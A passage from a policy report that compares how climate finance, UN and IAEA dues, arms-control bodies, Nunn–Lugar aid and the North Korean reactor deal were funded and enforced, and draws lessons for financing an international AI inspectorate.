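The conference also left open a proposed target of $120 billion a year for adaptation, three times the $40 billion that donors had promised in 2021. A year earlier in Belém, Brazil, the parties had called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035 but had not specified that wealthy countries must pay for it, as Devex's *The 3 big outcomes of COP30's final plenary* noted. They also had not committed to making the money additional to the $300 billion, according to Eco-Business' *Global climate talks end with adaptation disagreements and no fossil fuel pledge*. Donors could therefore triple adaptation finance by moving money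 from solar farms to sea walls. The main bloc of developing countries objected in Antalya that they could not plan against "a goal without a baseline, a trajectory and a means of tracking", as Hong (2026) reported in *Parties clash over adaptation finance re*.

The main finance decision the parties adopted sets up two years of talks. According to Palmuu (2026), *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, the talks will include workshops, written submissions and an annual report by two co-chairs. Ministers will also hold a round table on how countries are carrying out the $300 billion goal. Developing countries wanted the talks to focus on the duty in the first paragraph of Article 9. Developed countries insisted that the talks cover the whole article, and wanted to discuss new contributors. They also secured a clause requiring the talks to be "non-punitive". The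 decision does not require any donor to pay more or to announce what it will pay.

### What a court could do

The International Court of Justice held in its July 2025 opinion that the finance duty is binding, relying on the word "shall" in both treaties. It also held that developed countries have a binding duty to report on the finance they expect to provide.

The court treats financial help as part of a wider duty to cooperate, which is an obligation of conduct. A donor must therefore show due diligence and good faith, and good faith includes taking account of the decisions the parties adopt at their conferences. This gives the $300 billion goal some legal weight, since a donor that ignored it completely could hardly claim good faith. Whether a donor pays enough has to be judged case by case, on factors such as what it can afford and what developing countries need.

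The opinion also helps donor countries. The court observed that a country's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its present circumstances. A European government could cite that to argue that Singapore or Saudi Arabia should no longer count as developing.

If an island state sued a donor for cutting its climate finance from $4 billion a year to $400 million, both states would first have to accept the court's authority, which parties to the 1992 convention may do but are not required to. The island would then have to prove that the donor had not acted with diligence. The donor might have a defence if it were in a deep recession, but a weaker one if it had raised its other spending.

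If the island won, the court could order the donor to perform its duty, but it would have trouble naming a sum because the treaties don't set each donor's share. The donor might raise its payments to $1 billion and claim that it now complied. Compensation would be even harder to win, because the island would have to trace a particular loss to the missing money.

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can open a case when a developed country fails to submit its required report on future finance, but not when the country reports on time that it plans to pay almost nothing.

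### When the largest economy leaves

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017 and it took effect in November 2020, but the country rejoined under President Biden the following February. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention. Leaving the convention requires a year's notice, so the duty in its Article 4 binds the United States until January 2027 at the earliest.

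The United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the UN's largest fund for climate projects, in 2014 and another $3 billion in 2023, but paid $2 billion in all. The first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017, more than three years before the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect, and the second cancelled the remaining $4 billion in 2025. Gabbatiss reports that nobody expects a new American pledge. A notice period evidently does little to protect funding when a government can stop paying on its first day.

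Leaving also cost the United States nothing. Under an assessed scale, its unpaid contributions would have stayed on record as arrears. Without an assessed share, it left no debt that anyone could calculate. The next president could rejoin without settling a bill, which makes returning easier but also lowers the cost of leaving again.

The remaining donors face no formal increase either. Under assessed dues their shares would go up, but here the $300 billion goal stays the same and each donor can leave it to the others to fill the gap.

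### Did the goal raise spending?

Supporters of the goal can point to the growth in climate finance while it was in force. Direct public finance from donor governments rose by $18.5 billion, or 82%, between 2013 and 2022, and finance through development banks and climate funds rose by $35 billion, or 226%, according to OECD figures reported by Zawya. The 2022 total reached a level that the OECD, in earlier scenarios, had not expected until 2025.

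This could have worked through public pressure. The OECD published a total that journalists could compare with a round-number goal, the shortfall embarrassed donors at every conference, and finance ministries announced multi-year pledges to close it. As a group, donors mostly kept those pledges, although they faced no penalty for missing them. Direct public finance reached $43.9 billion in 2024, slightly more than they had pledged in advance, with some donors missing their own targets and others exceeding them.

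Critics reply that governments chose the easiest ways to raise the total. Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups on debt and development, argues in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* that direct public funding did not drive the recent increases. From 2022 to 2024 the official total rose by $20.8 billion, but direct public finance rose by only about $3 billion. The rest came from development banks, which borrow much of what they lend, and from private investors.

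Nobody knows what donors would have spent without the goal. Wind and solar power became much cheaper during those years, and development banks would probably have lent more for them anyway. The goal most likely raised the total somewhat, mainly in loans, while budgets were growing. Pledges still fell by 70% once budgets tightened, only two years after governments had agreed on a larger goal.

A collective target also makes it easy for donors to blame others. A donor that pays little can point to one that pays less, and in Antalya the developed countries pointed to possible new contributors outside their group. These complaints may be fair, since China has the world's second-largest economy and the United States pays nothing. But without individual shares, they don't establish what Germany or Japan ought to pay next year.

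### Shares and counting rules for an AI treaty

An AI treaty that promised only a total, such as "$1 billion a year for safety research", would repeat the climate treaties' mistake. Assigning each party a share would fix this only if the treaty also defined which money counts. At the ozone fund's ceiling of 22%, the United States would have owed $22 billion of a $100 billion total, and the roughly $11 billion it reported for 2024 would have covered half. If the parties had divided only the $43.9 billion of direct public finance, the United States would have owed $9.7 billion and paid in full.

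The simplest counting rule is to accept only cash paid into a common fund by a fixed date. But governments will want credit for other contributions, most likely computing capacity. A cloud company might charge a list price of $3 for an hour on a chip that costs it $1 to provide. Ten million hours would then count as $30 million at the list price but $10 million at cost, just as the metro loan's face value is higher than its value to the borrower. The treaty should specify whether list price or cost applies before anyone stands to gain or lose from the choice.

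Drafters need a baseline to stop governments from relabelling existing spending as new. They could count only what a government spends on safety research above its average for the three years before the talks began. This would be somewhat unfair to countries that already fund such research. A country that already spent $80 million a year would have to spend $100 million to earn $20 million of credit, while a country that had spent nothing would earn the same credit for its first $20 million. Cash dues would avoid this calculation, although a government could still pay them by cutting its own research grants.

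Drafters should also avoid a fixed list of payers. The climate convention's list dates from 1992, and governments have spent much of the time since arguing about whether countries that have grown rich should be added. The ranking of countries in AI could change within five years. A rule that assigned shares by computing capacity or national income, recalculated every three years, would bring in new payers without a new negotiation. The treaty could also make each party liable for its full contribution for the current funding period even if it withdrew, so that a party leaving in the first year would still owe its contributions for the second and third.

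Governments might refuse precise funding obligations. In Paris, the Obama administration wanted an agreement it could join without a Senate vote, and a fixed American share of the $100 billion goal would probably have ruled that out. A vague duty that nearly every country accepts may raise more money than a precise one that the largest payer rejects. This argument is weaker for AI inspection because the sums are much smaller. A budget of $500 million a year is one six-hundredth of the 2035 climate goal of $300 billion a year.

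## United Nations and nuclear agency dues: what happens when members do not pay

The climate treaties leave it unclear what each donor owes, but the United Nations bills every member for an exact sum with a due date. Under the UN Charter, members that fall far behind can lose their vote. Even so, the largest payer owed the UN more than $4 billion in late 2026 and could still vote.

### The two-year rule

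Article 17 of the Charter obliges members to pay the UN's expenses. The Secretariat bills members for the regular budget each January, and they should pay within 30 days. Only a minority do, according to ISHR, a human rights group in Geneva. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Liquidity Crisis* (2024) explains that a late payer faces no penalty until it is far behind.

Under Article 19, reproduced in the United Nations' *About Finance and Budget*, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed the contributions due for the previous two full years. The Assembly can still let the member vote if it accepts that conditions beyond the member's control prevented payment.

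Suppose a member owes $100 million a year and pays nothing for two years. At the start of the third year it owes $200 million and loses its vote. If it then pays $1 million, its debt drops below the threshold and it gets the vote back. To keep its vote after that, it has to pay about $100 million a year, but it never has to pay off the remaining $199 million. In effect, the rule allows every member a permanent interest-free loan of almost two years' dues.

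The penalty mostly falls on small or troubled states. Venezuela and eight other countries had lost their votes by February 2026, according to Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026). In an earlier round, Dominica needed to pay only $20,580 to recover its vote, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Lebanon, South Sudan Lose UN Voting Rights Over Dues*. Some debtors have the money but can't send it. Iran lost its vote in 2021 because American sanctions blocked its bank transfers, and recovered it when South Korea released Iranian funds it had frozen.

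### The peacekeeping dispute of the 1960s

The first serious test of Article 19 came when the Soviet Union refused to pay for the UN forces sent to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956 and to the Congo in 1960. The Congo operation cost more each year than the whole regular budget. The General Assembly had set up the Suez force, but the Soviet Union argued that only the Security Council, where it had a veto, could decide on such operations and their financing. France also refused to pay for the Congo operation.

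The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17. In its *Certain Expenses* opinion of July 1962, the court answered yes by nine votes to five. It found that Article 17 covers more than administrative costs such as salaries and buildings, and that the Security Council has primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace. It added that when the UN acts to fulfil one of its stated purposes, it is presumed to be acting within its powers. The Assembly accepted the opinion that December. The Soviet and French judges had dissented, and their governments still refused to pay.

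By late 1964 the Soviet Union owed more than two years' dues. The United States wanted the General Assembly to take away the Soviet vote, but many members feared that the Soviet Union would then leave the UN. They avoided the question by going through almost the entire 1964–65 session without a vote. In August 1965 the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, announced that the United States would stop insisting on the penalty. He added that if others could refuse to pay for activities they opposed, the United States reserved the right to do the same.

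It has used that right since 1980, according to *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025) by the UN analyst Eugene Chen, who writes as casquebleu. The *Certain Expenses* opinion settled what members owed, but enforcement still depended on members being willing to punish a superpower for not paying. An AI treaty could at least avoid the legal dispute by listing the expensive and unpopular activities that dues must cover, such as searches for hidden data centres, which a government under suspicion would call unauthorised.

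### Arrears in 2026

The United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025, according to *Written Testimony of Peter Yeo, President of the Better World Campaign* (2026). Yeo's organisation lobbies for American funding of the UN. The United States resumed payments in February 2026 with about $160 million, Newsday reported. In September it paid $725 million more, plus $102 million for peacekeeping, according to Arab News' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). The closing figures below come from the Congressional Research Service, as summarised in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

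| American account with the UN | Regular budget | Peacekeeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owed in early February 2026 | $2.20 billion | $1.80 billion | $4.00 billion |
| Reported payments, February to September | $885 million | $102 million | $987 million |
| Owed on 30 September 2026 | $1.31 billion | $2.95 billion | $4.26 billion |

The United States paid nearly $1 billion but ended up deeper in debt because new peacekeeping bills arrived in the meantime. Part of this debt grows automatically because the UN charges the United States 26.15% of peacekeeping costs, while a law Congress passed in 1994 caps American payments at 25%. On a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, the difference adds about $59 million a year, even if Congress approves the maximum the law allows. The United States also disputes the UN's figure for what it owes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million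 payment towards large UN debt*.

Members owed a total of $1.46 billion to the regular budget in October 2026, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). The United States owed about nine-tenths of the total. In the spring, the next largest debtors were China, with $429 million, and Japan, with $152 million, according to the United Nations.

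China pays its UN dues, but it pays them late. PassBlue's *We've Prevented a Crash, Says UN Controller About the Organization's Cash Woes* (2026) reported that China still owed $428 million in July and cleared its regular dues in early September, shortly before the new session of the UN General Assembly. A payment made seven months late still counts as payment in full, but the UN can't use it to pay salaries in the spring.

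### What the shortage stopped

In October 2025 the UN began cutting the staff of its peacekeeping missions by a quarter, withdrawing more than 13,000 soldiers and police. The Congo mission shrank from nearly 10,500 troops to just over 8,100. It is supposed to monitor a ceasefire between government forces and rebels backed by Rwanda, but Secretary-General Guterres reported that it would need another 1,500 to 2,500 troops to cover the area. The United States had sponsored the peace deal and voted to renew the mission, so by not paying, it undermined its own policy.

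For 2026 the Assembly cut the regular budget by $270 million and abolished 2,900 posts. Yeo presents these cuts as reforms that the United States wanted, and they would probably have been smaller without the cash shortage. The shortage has hit human rights work especially hard, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026). Countries that send peacekeepers also wait longer for reimbursement, so some poor countries are in effect lending the UN money because richer members pay late.

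An AI inspectorate would be at least as vulnerable to unpaid dues. A peacekeeping force that loses a quarter of its troops can still patrol the main roads, but if an inspectorate had to stop visiting a quarter of its data centres, a government could move its illegal training run to one of them, provided it knew or could guess which ones had been dropped.

### Refunds of money nobody had paid

Until 2026, an accounting rule made every shortage worse. At the end of a budget period, the UN had to subtract any unspent money from its members' next bills, even when the money was unspent only because members had never paid it.

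Suppose a body has a budget of $100 million, and one member with a 22% share pays nothing. The body collects and spends $78 million. Its accounts show $22 million unspent, so it takes $22 million off the next year's bills. It can then bill only $78 million for another $100 million budget, and if the same member again pays nothing, it collects about $61 million. The member that did not pay also gets its share of the credit, nearly $5 million.

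In June 2026 the Assembly's budget committee agreed to a four-year trial of a new rule that the UN returns unspent money only if it actually received it. The UN now expects to return about $320 million within a year instead of $1.5 billion, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. Chandramouli Ramanathan, the UN's controller, welcomed the change but said it was not a solution. At the time, the regular budget had enough cash to last through August, Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reported. The old rule had lasted 75 years, so drafters should check their treaty's refund clause before the treaty takes effect.

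### Why a large member can afford to pay late

A member that pays late saves money, because the UN charges no interest and inflation gradually reduces the value of the debt. The American bill for the regular budget in 2026 was $767 million. If the US government borrows at 4%, withholding that sum for a year saves it about $31 million, and withholding the whole $4.26 billion saves about $170 million a year.

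Losing the vote would also matter less to the United States than to most countries. Article 19 applies only to the General Assembly, whose resolutions on most subjects do not bind members. The United States would keep its seat and veto in the Security Council. GZERO Media's *The UN's major donor syndrome* quotes an analyst named Schaefer, who therefore considers the penalty more symbolic than practical.

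Events in 2026 suggest that the two-year rule still has some effect. Chen had calculated that the United States would lose its vote in 2027 unless it paid perhaps $1 billion, and thought such a payment highly unlikely. The United States then paid $987 million, and a UN spokesman confirmed that it was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027, according to a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. The match with Chen's estimate may be partly a coincidence, because Congress had voted nearly full funding for the year and the administration tied its payments to UN reform. But a government hostile to much of the UN's work paid roughly the minimum needed to keep its vote, which is what the rule encourages a debtor to do.

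### The nuclear agency's two budgets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Its statute requires all members to share the cost of inspections, which the agency calls safeguards. Members' shares are based on the UN's scale of dues, adjusted so that poorer members pay less towards safeguards. Technical cooperation, such as equipping cancer clinics or breeding hardier crops, depends mainly on a voluntary fund. Members agree on a target for that fund each year, and each has a suggested share but is not required to pay it.

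By the mid-2020s the compulsory budget was a little over €400 million a year, of which safeguards took about €150 million. The target for the voluntary technical cooperation fund was about €90 million in 2022. Members usually supply around nine-tenths of that target, so in ordinary years the fund has collected about as large a share of its money as many compulsory funds. Unlike with compulsory dues, however, a large donor that objects to a project can lawfully withhold its money.

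In practice, compulsory dues do not cover the full cost of IAEA safeguards. Donations have typically met between a tenth and a fifth of it, and about 20 governments also lend experts or develop equipment. The IAEA has relied on donations most for new and urgent work. When it began checking Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal, probably the most closely watched inspection in the world, it put the cost at €9.2 million a year. In 2018 it still needed donations for €4 million of that, or 43%.

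The nuclear agency's compulsory budget hardly grows in real terms, because since the mid-1980s the large payers have mostly insisted on "zero real growth", meaning that the budget rises only with prices. In 2003 members agreed to the first substantial real increase for safeguards in almost 20 years. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards then grew by more than a quarter between 2010 and the early 2020s. If an inspectorate's workload grows by 3% a year and its real budget stays the same, after ten years it has about 26% less money for each unit of work.

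The IAEA has made up some of the difference by using cameras, electronic seals and remote monitoring, and by concentrating on the countries and facilities where cheating seems most likely. Some of these changes improved inspections, and the agency might have been less likely to make them if its budget had grown every year. An AI agency would have less room to economise at first, because it would not yet have a trusted remote monitoring system. Its workload would also grow much faster than 3% a year if companies kept building data centres or if advances in algorithms forced inspectors to search for smaller clusters.

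Members that pay their dues in full and on time can therefore still weaken an inspectorate by refusing every budget increase. Over ten years, this may do more damage than paying six months late. Drafters could reduce this risk by linking the inspection budget to a measure of workload, such as the number of declared chips, so that the budget rises with the workload unless members vote against the increase.

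### Penalties in the arms control bodies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the Preparatory Commission for the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty also take away the votes of members that owe dues, but their rules differ from the UN's. The treaty is not yet in force, so for now the commission runs its worldwide network of sensors and collects dues from the countries that have signed.

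| Body | When a member loses its vote | Where it loses it |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Arrears reach two full years' dues | General Assembly only |
| IAEA | Arrears reach two full years' dues | The whole agency, including its board |
| OPCW | Arrears reach two full years' dues | The whole organisation, including its executive council |
| Test-ban Preparatory Commission | It has not paid in full within 365 days of the bill | The commission |

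The Preparatory Commission's rule is much the strictest. The member in the earlier example, which owed $200 million and paid $1 million to recover its vote at the UN, would get nothing for that payment here. It would have to clear the overdue bill. (If the test-ban treaty enters into force, the permanent organisation will use the two-year rule, so the temporary body is stricter than the one that would replace it.)

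A strict rule has not stopped selective payment. In 2001 the Bush administration announced that it would keep paying for the test-ban treaty's sensors but not for preparations for on-site inspections. The United States had signed the treaty but the Senate had refused to ratify it, and the sensors provided data that the American government wanted anyway. Under an AI treaty, a government could likewise pay for reports on foreign data centres but not for inspections that might include its own.

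All of these bodies also prefer to decide by consensus, which makes a vote less valuable. A debtor that has lost its vote can still attend and argue, and other governments may go on accommodating it because they want its money.

The OPCW also receives income from the countries it inspects. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that possesses chemical weapons pays for their destruction and normally for the inspectors who watch it. This left the OPCW waiting for refunds from the governments it was inspecting, though it seems fair that the countries that create the need for inspection bear the cost. Slow refunds and late dues caused a cash crisis in 2001, and the organisation had to cut back its inspections. An AI treaty that billed countries for inspections of their data centres should collect the money in advance.

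### Lifeline or lever

Compulsory dues have kept organisations running through disputes that would probably have ended voluntary funding. In 2011 the United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, because its members had admitted Palestine. UNESCO immediately lost 22% of its dues and made deep cuts, but it survived on the rest, which other members still owed regardless of their views on the dispute.

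Recording unpaid dues as a debt can also lead a member to pay years later. In 1987 the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev announced that it would pay its peacekeeping arrears of about $200 million. When the United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, it agreed to pay off $619 million in arrears, although it announced in 2025 that it would withdraw again. The United States owed no such debt for the pledges to the Green Climate Fund that it cancelled in 2025.

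There is also strong evidence that dues give large payers leverage. In 1985 Congress voted to cut American contributions to the UN unless large payers got more say over the budget. The Assembly agreed the following year to seek consensus on budgets, which gives any major payer something close to a veto. In 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million in arrears on conditions that included a lower American share. The Assembly then reduced the ceiling on any member's share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%. At the 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, that reduction saves the United States about $104 million a year. Other members cover the difference, so the American refusal to pay raised their dues.

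Fear of losing a member's dues may also have influenced the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In 2002 the United States, which paid about 22% of the OPCW's budget, campaigned to remove its director-general, José Bustani, accusing him of mismanagement. The director-general was supposed to be independent of the governments his inspectors visited. But the organisation was already short of cash, and some delegates feared that the United States would stop paying if he stayed. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The United States also had diplomatic power, so it is unclear how much the money mattered.

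Yeo argues that withholding dues is bad tactics. The UN cut the cost of each peacekeeper by 18% between 2010 and 2015, when the United States was mostly up to date on its payments, and American diplomats later negotiated the US peacekeeping rate down from 28.4% to 26.1%. When the United States stopped funding UNESCO, China became the agency's largest funder and gained influence there. The UNESCO argument is persuasive, but the one about rates is weaker. The five permanent members of the Security Council share a surcharge on peacekeeping, and China's part of it rose with its economy, so the American rate would probably have fallen without much negotiation.

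Large payers also have a fair complaint. Schaefer points out that countries that pay very little often vote on budgets that others will fund. A state that paid 22% of an AI agency's costs would reasonably want to know that the agency's inspectors were competent and the money was well spent. But a government can withhold its dues to demand audited accounts, which is legitimate, or to demand that the agency leave one company's data centre alone, which is not.

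On balance, the record supports compulsory dues, because they bring in money from governments that would otherwise give nothing. But they protect an organisation's existence much better than its independence. The UN can keep operating with 2,900 fewer posts, but an inspectorate loses most of its value if its largest payer can influence where it inspects, even if it can always pay its staff.

### Making the lever shorter

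With a 15% ceiling, the most the United States could withhold from the $500 million AI agency in the earlier example would be $75 million, down from $110 million. In 1985 the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, suggested a lower ceiling at the UN for this reason. A lower ceiling means that smaller members pay more, and some of them often pay late.

An agency's income is safer with several large payers than with one or two. If five members each paid 20%, the agency could lose any one of them and keep four-fifths of its income, compared with half if the United States and China each paid 50%. Rivalry between large payers may help, since neither wants the other to be the inspectors' main source of money, but it does not guarantee payment. The UN's two largest payers were both late in 2025 and 2026, for unrelated reasons, and two rivals might both prefer weak inspections.

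A reserve lets the agency refuse a demand without dismissing inspectors the next month. The UN's $250 million working capital fund covers about 26 days of the regular budget, and the UN had borrowed all of it by October 2025. The AI agency would need a reserve of $110 million to operate for a full year without the American contribution. Members could build that reserve over five years by adding 4.4% to their dues. The treaty would have to forbid members from taking the money back as a credit whenever a budget was tight.

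The penalty for debt should take effect after one year, last until the member has paid in full, and apply in the executive body as well as the general assembly. It should matter most in the body where large states have real power, which under MIRI's November draft is the Executive Council. Each Council member has a veto, so suspending a debtor's veto would be a far heavier penalty than Article 19, and the United States and China might refuse to accept it for that reason.

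Charging interest on late dues would remove the financial gain from delaying payment. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, charges 3% a year for the first six months and 6% after that. If the United States paid its 2026 UN regular-budget dues a year late, interest at those rates would cost it about $35 million, slightly more than the $31 million it would save by holding on to the money.

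The agency could also bill the other members for whatever a debtor failed to pay. If the United States withheld its $110 million, the other members' dues would rise by 28%, and China would owe another $28 million. That is a small sum for a government that wants to know what is happening in American data centres. But a state that expects others to cover its share has less reason to pay, so the treaty should require the debtor to repay the other members with interest.

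## Paying for disarmament and for safer work: Nunn–Lugar and the North Korean reactor deal

Members' dues pay for inspectors to check that a country has given up a weapon or a weapons programme. In two cases from the 1990s, governments also paid a rival to give it up. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, which lasted about two decades in Russia, the United States helped the former Soviet republics destroy weapons and find civilian work for weapons scientists. A group of countries also promised North Korea two nuclear reactors in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme, but that deal collapsed after eight years.

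### The Nunn–Lugar programme

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had about 30,000 nuclear weapons and an estimated 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office that runs the American aid programme. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed that the United States pay to secure and destroy them. The Senate agreed, 86 to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed the law two weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2012), which Nunn co-founded.

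The programme rested on an American statute and on agreements in which each recipient accepted American audits and exempted the aid from tax; no treaty obliged the United States to pay. The president had to certify every year that a recipient was committed to several conditions, such as spending substantial sums of its own on destroying weapons. A later version of the law, available on the legal website Justia, also required the Pentagon to notify Congress at least 15 days before committing any money. In 2002 the administration would not certify that Russia was honouring its arms control commitments, and new projects stopped for months until Congress allowed a waiver.

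The first law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million from its existing budget. The programme received $409.2 million in 2006 (Congressional Research Service, 2006) and $425.6 million in 2008 (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Congress kept voting roughly the same dollar amount under presidents of both parties, although inflation had reduced its value by nearly a third since 1992. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Ups Nonproliferation Spending for '08* reported that Congress gave nonproliferation work as a whole more for 2008 than President George W. Bush had requested.

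The results below come from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), which covers the former Soviet Union and Albania.

| Item | Stock around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Share of 2018 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 82% |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 72% |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 76% |
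| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 83% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 100% |
| Declared chemical agent, in tonnes | 39,986 | 4,128 | 75% |

"Deactivated" means that technicians took the warhead off its missile. The United States did not watch Russia dismantle the warheads. Russia had to eliminate many of these missiles anyway under the START treaties, so the aid mostly sped up their elimination. The programme probably mattered more in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which inherited nuclear weapons in 1991 and had given them all up by the end of 1996.

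The Pentagon delivered most of the aid by hiring contractors to supply equipment or do the work, rather than by giving governments cash, and American teams checked the results. The Pentagon still lost money when it built something before getting a firm commitment. It spent about $100 million on a plant to dispose of rocket fuel, but Russia disclosed in 2002 that it had used the fuel for space launches. The Pentagon then began asking for firmer written commitments.

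### Helping Russia destroy its chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries that possess chemical weapons to pay for destroying them. It also requires members to cooperate when another member asks for help with methods of destruction, and it does not forbid donations. American aid reduced Russia's costs, but Russia remained responsible for them. Russia had to destroy the weapons even if the aid came late, so its obligation did not depend on aid as the conditional obligations in the ozone treaty do.

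The United States concentrated on a depot at Shchuchye, in western Siberia, which held about two million shells and warheads containing nerve agent. Some were small enough to fit in a briefcase, so theft was a serious worry. The United States spent about $1 billion on a destruction plant there, which the *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program* describes as arguably the largest of its kind in the world. The American target was to destroy 5,477 tonnes, nearly all of it at this depot, or 14% of Russia's declared stockpile. Germany, Britain, Canada and others helped at other sites, but Russia paid most of the total cost.

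For two years, Congress refused to fund construction at Shchuchye, partly because members doubted Russia's account of its stockpile and wanted others to pay more. When it restored the money, it required Russia to account fully for its stockpile and contribute at least $25 million a year. The plant opened in 2009, and Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017, five years after the convention's final deadline. Withholding the money secured a Russian contribution but delayed the destruction of the nerve agent.

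An AI treaty could combine the same two rules. Each country would be responsible for the cost of closing its own banned data centres, and other countries could pay part of that cost if delay would endanger them. Those countries could release the money in instalments after inspection, as the ozone fund does.

### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian research

Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The MIRI treaty drafts cite this center as a precedent.

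The centre made its first grants in 1994. Teams that included former weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, and donors chose which to fund from those the teams' own governments had approved. The centre paid the scientists directly and tax-free, in instalments, after checking their progress. A few hundred dollars a month was a good income for scientists whose institutes were months behind with salaries.

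By about 2010 the centre had committed more than $800 million to some 2,700 projects, and more than 70,000 people had worked on them. That is roughly $11,000 per person over the whole period, including the cost of equipment. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency reports that Nunn–Lugar provided civilian jobs for over 22,000 former weapons scientists. This figure is probably lower because the centre had several donors and counted everyone who worked on a project.

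#### Whether the grants kept scientists from going abroad

The best evidence comes from Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), which surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among the rest, according to the Wilson Center's account of a lecture by Ball, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

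If the grants caused the whole difference, donors changed one answer for every eight scientists they paid, at about $90,000 per changed answer. That would be cheap if even a few of those scientists could have helped to build a bomb. But the scientists who won Western grants may already have had better prospects, or more sympathy for the West, than those who didn't. Russian grants made no difference to the answers, which is some evidence against the idea that successful scientists are simply more content at home.

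The survey also missed the most important group, because Russia's nuclear ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, where many of the bomb designers worked. The questions were about what people might do, and someone who would consider a job in Iran may never apply for one. The science centre's own programme funded the survey, so it had an interest in a good result, although a peer-reviewed journal published the findings.

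Few weapons scientists seem to have sold their secrets. In *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), Schweitzer, the centre's first director, reported that tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. This suggests that, without grants, most weapons scientists would probably have taken ordinary jobs in Russia. But *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a former director of a biological weapons institute who offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992. Nobody knew how many of his colleagues had gone to countries of concern.

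Scientists could also pass on knowledge without leaving home, and a grant for civilian work could not stop them from teaching missile design in the evening. Parrish and Robinson (2000) called such teaching "brain drain through training" and cited a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. The Russian government closed the course in 1998.

Donors could not always tell who needed redirecting, either. In 2007 American auditors examined a similar Department of Energy programme and found that more than half the scientists on the projects they reviewed had never claimed weapons experience. Some institutes were using the money to recruit young scientists. The programme may also have helped sustain institutes that still did military work.

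#### Why Russia left

Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the centre. Its economy had recovered, its officials disliked being treated as recipients of charity, and its security services had never been comfortable with foreigners visiting weapons institutes. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* adds that Russian scientists had lost political influence, so those who benefited most from the centre could do little to save it. The Russian parliament had never ratified the founding agreement. Russia completed its withdrawal in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

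Russia had also let its main Nunn–Lugar agreement with the United States expire in 2013. Both arrangements had given Americans access to sensitive sites in return for money that Russia badly needed. Once Russia no longer needed the money, it had less reason to allow access. An AI treaty that relied on aid to get inspectors into a country would face the same risk, so the right to inspect should continue after the payments end.

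### The North Korean reactor deal

In the early 1990s North Korea had one small reactor running at Yongbyon and two larger ones under construction. Their graphite-based design was well suited to making plutonium for bombs. Under the *Agreed Framework* (1994), North Korea would freeze these reactors and eventually dismantle them. The United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, the type most power companies use, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the energy it was giving up.

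According to Aoki's *KEDO* (2017), light-water reactors were the safer alternative because their waste is harder to divert to weapons and North Korea would have to import their fuel. The Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Dilemma* presented the critics' argument that the new reactors were so large that they could produce twice as much plutonium as the ones they replaced, and that one of them could make enough for about 50 bombs in roughly its first year. Extracting the plutonium would have meant removing the fuel early, which inspectors would probably have noticed, so the new reactors would have been safer only as long as North Korea let the inspectors stay.

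The deal tied each side's actions to the other's.

| Stage | North Korea's part | The other side's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | Freeze the old reactors under inspection | Begin oil deliveries | Completed |
| Reactor contract | Allow routine inspections at other sites | Agree terms for the new reactors | Contract in December 1995, inspections in March 1996 |
| Before key nuclear parts arrive | Comply fully with inspectors, including on past plutonium | Finish a significant portion of the project | Never reached |
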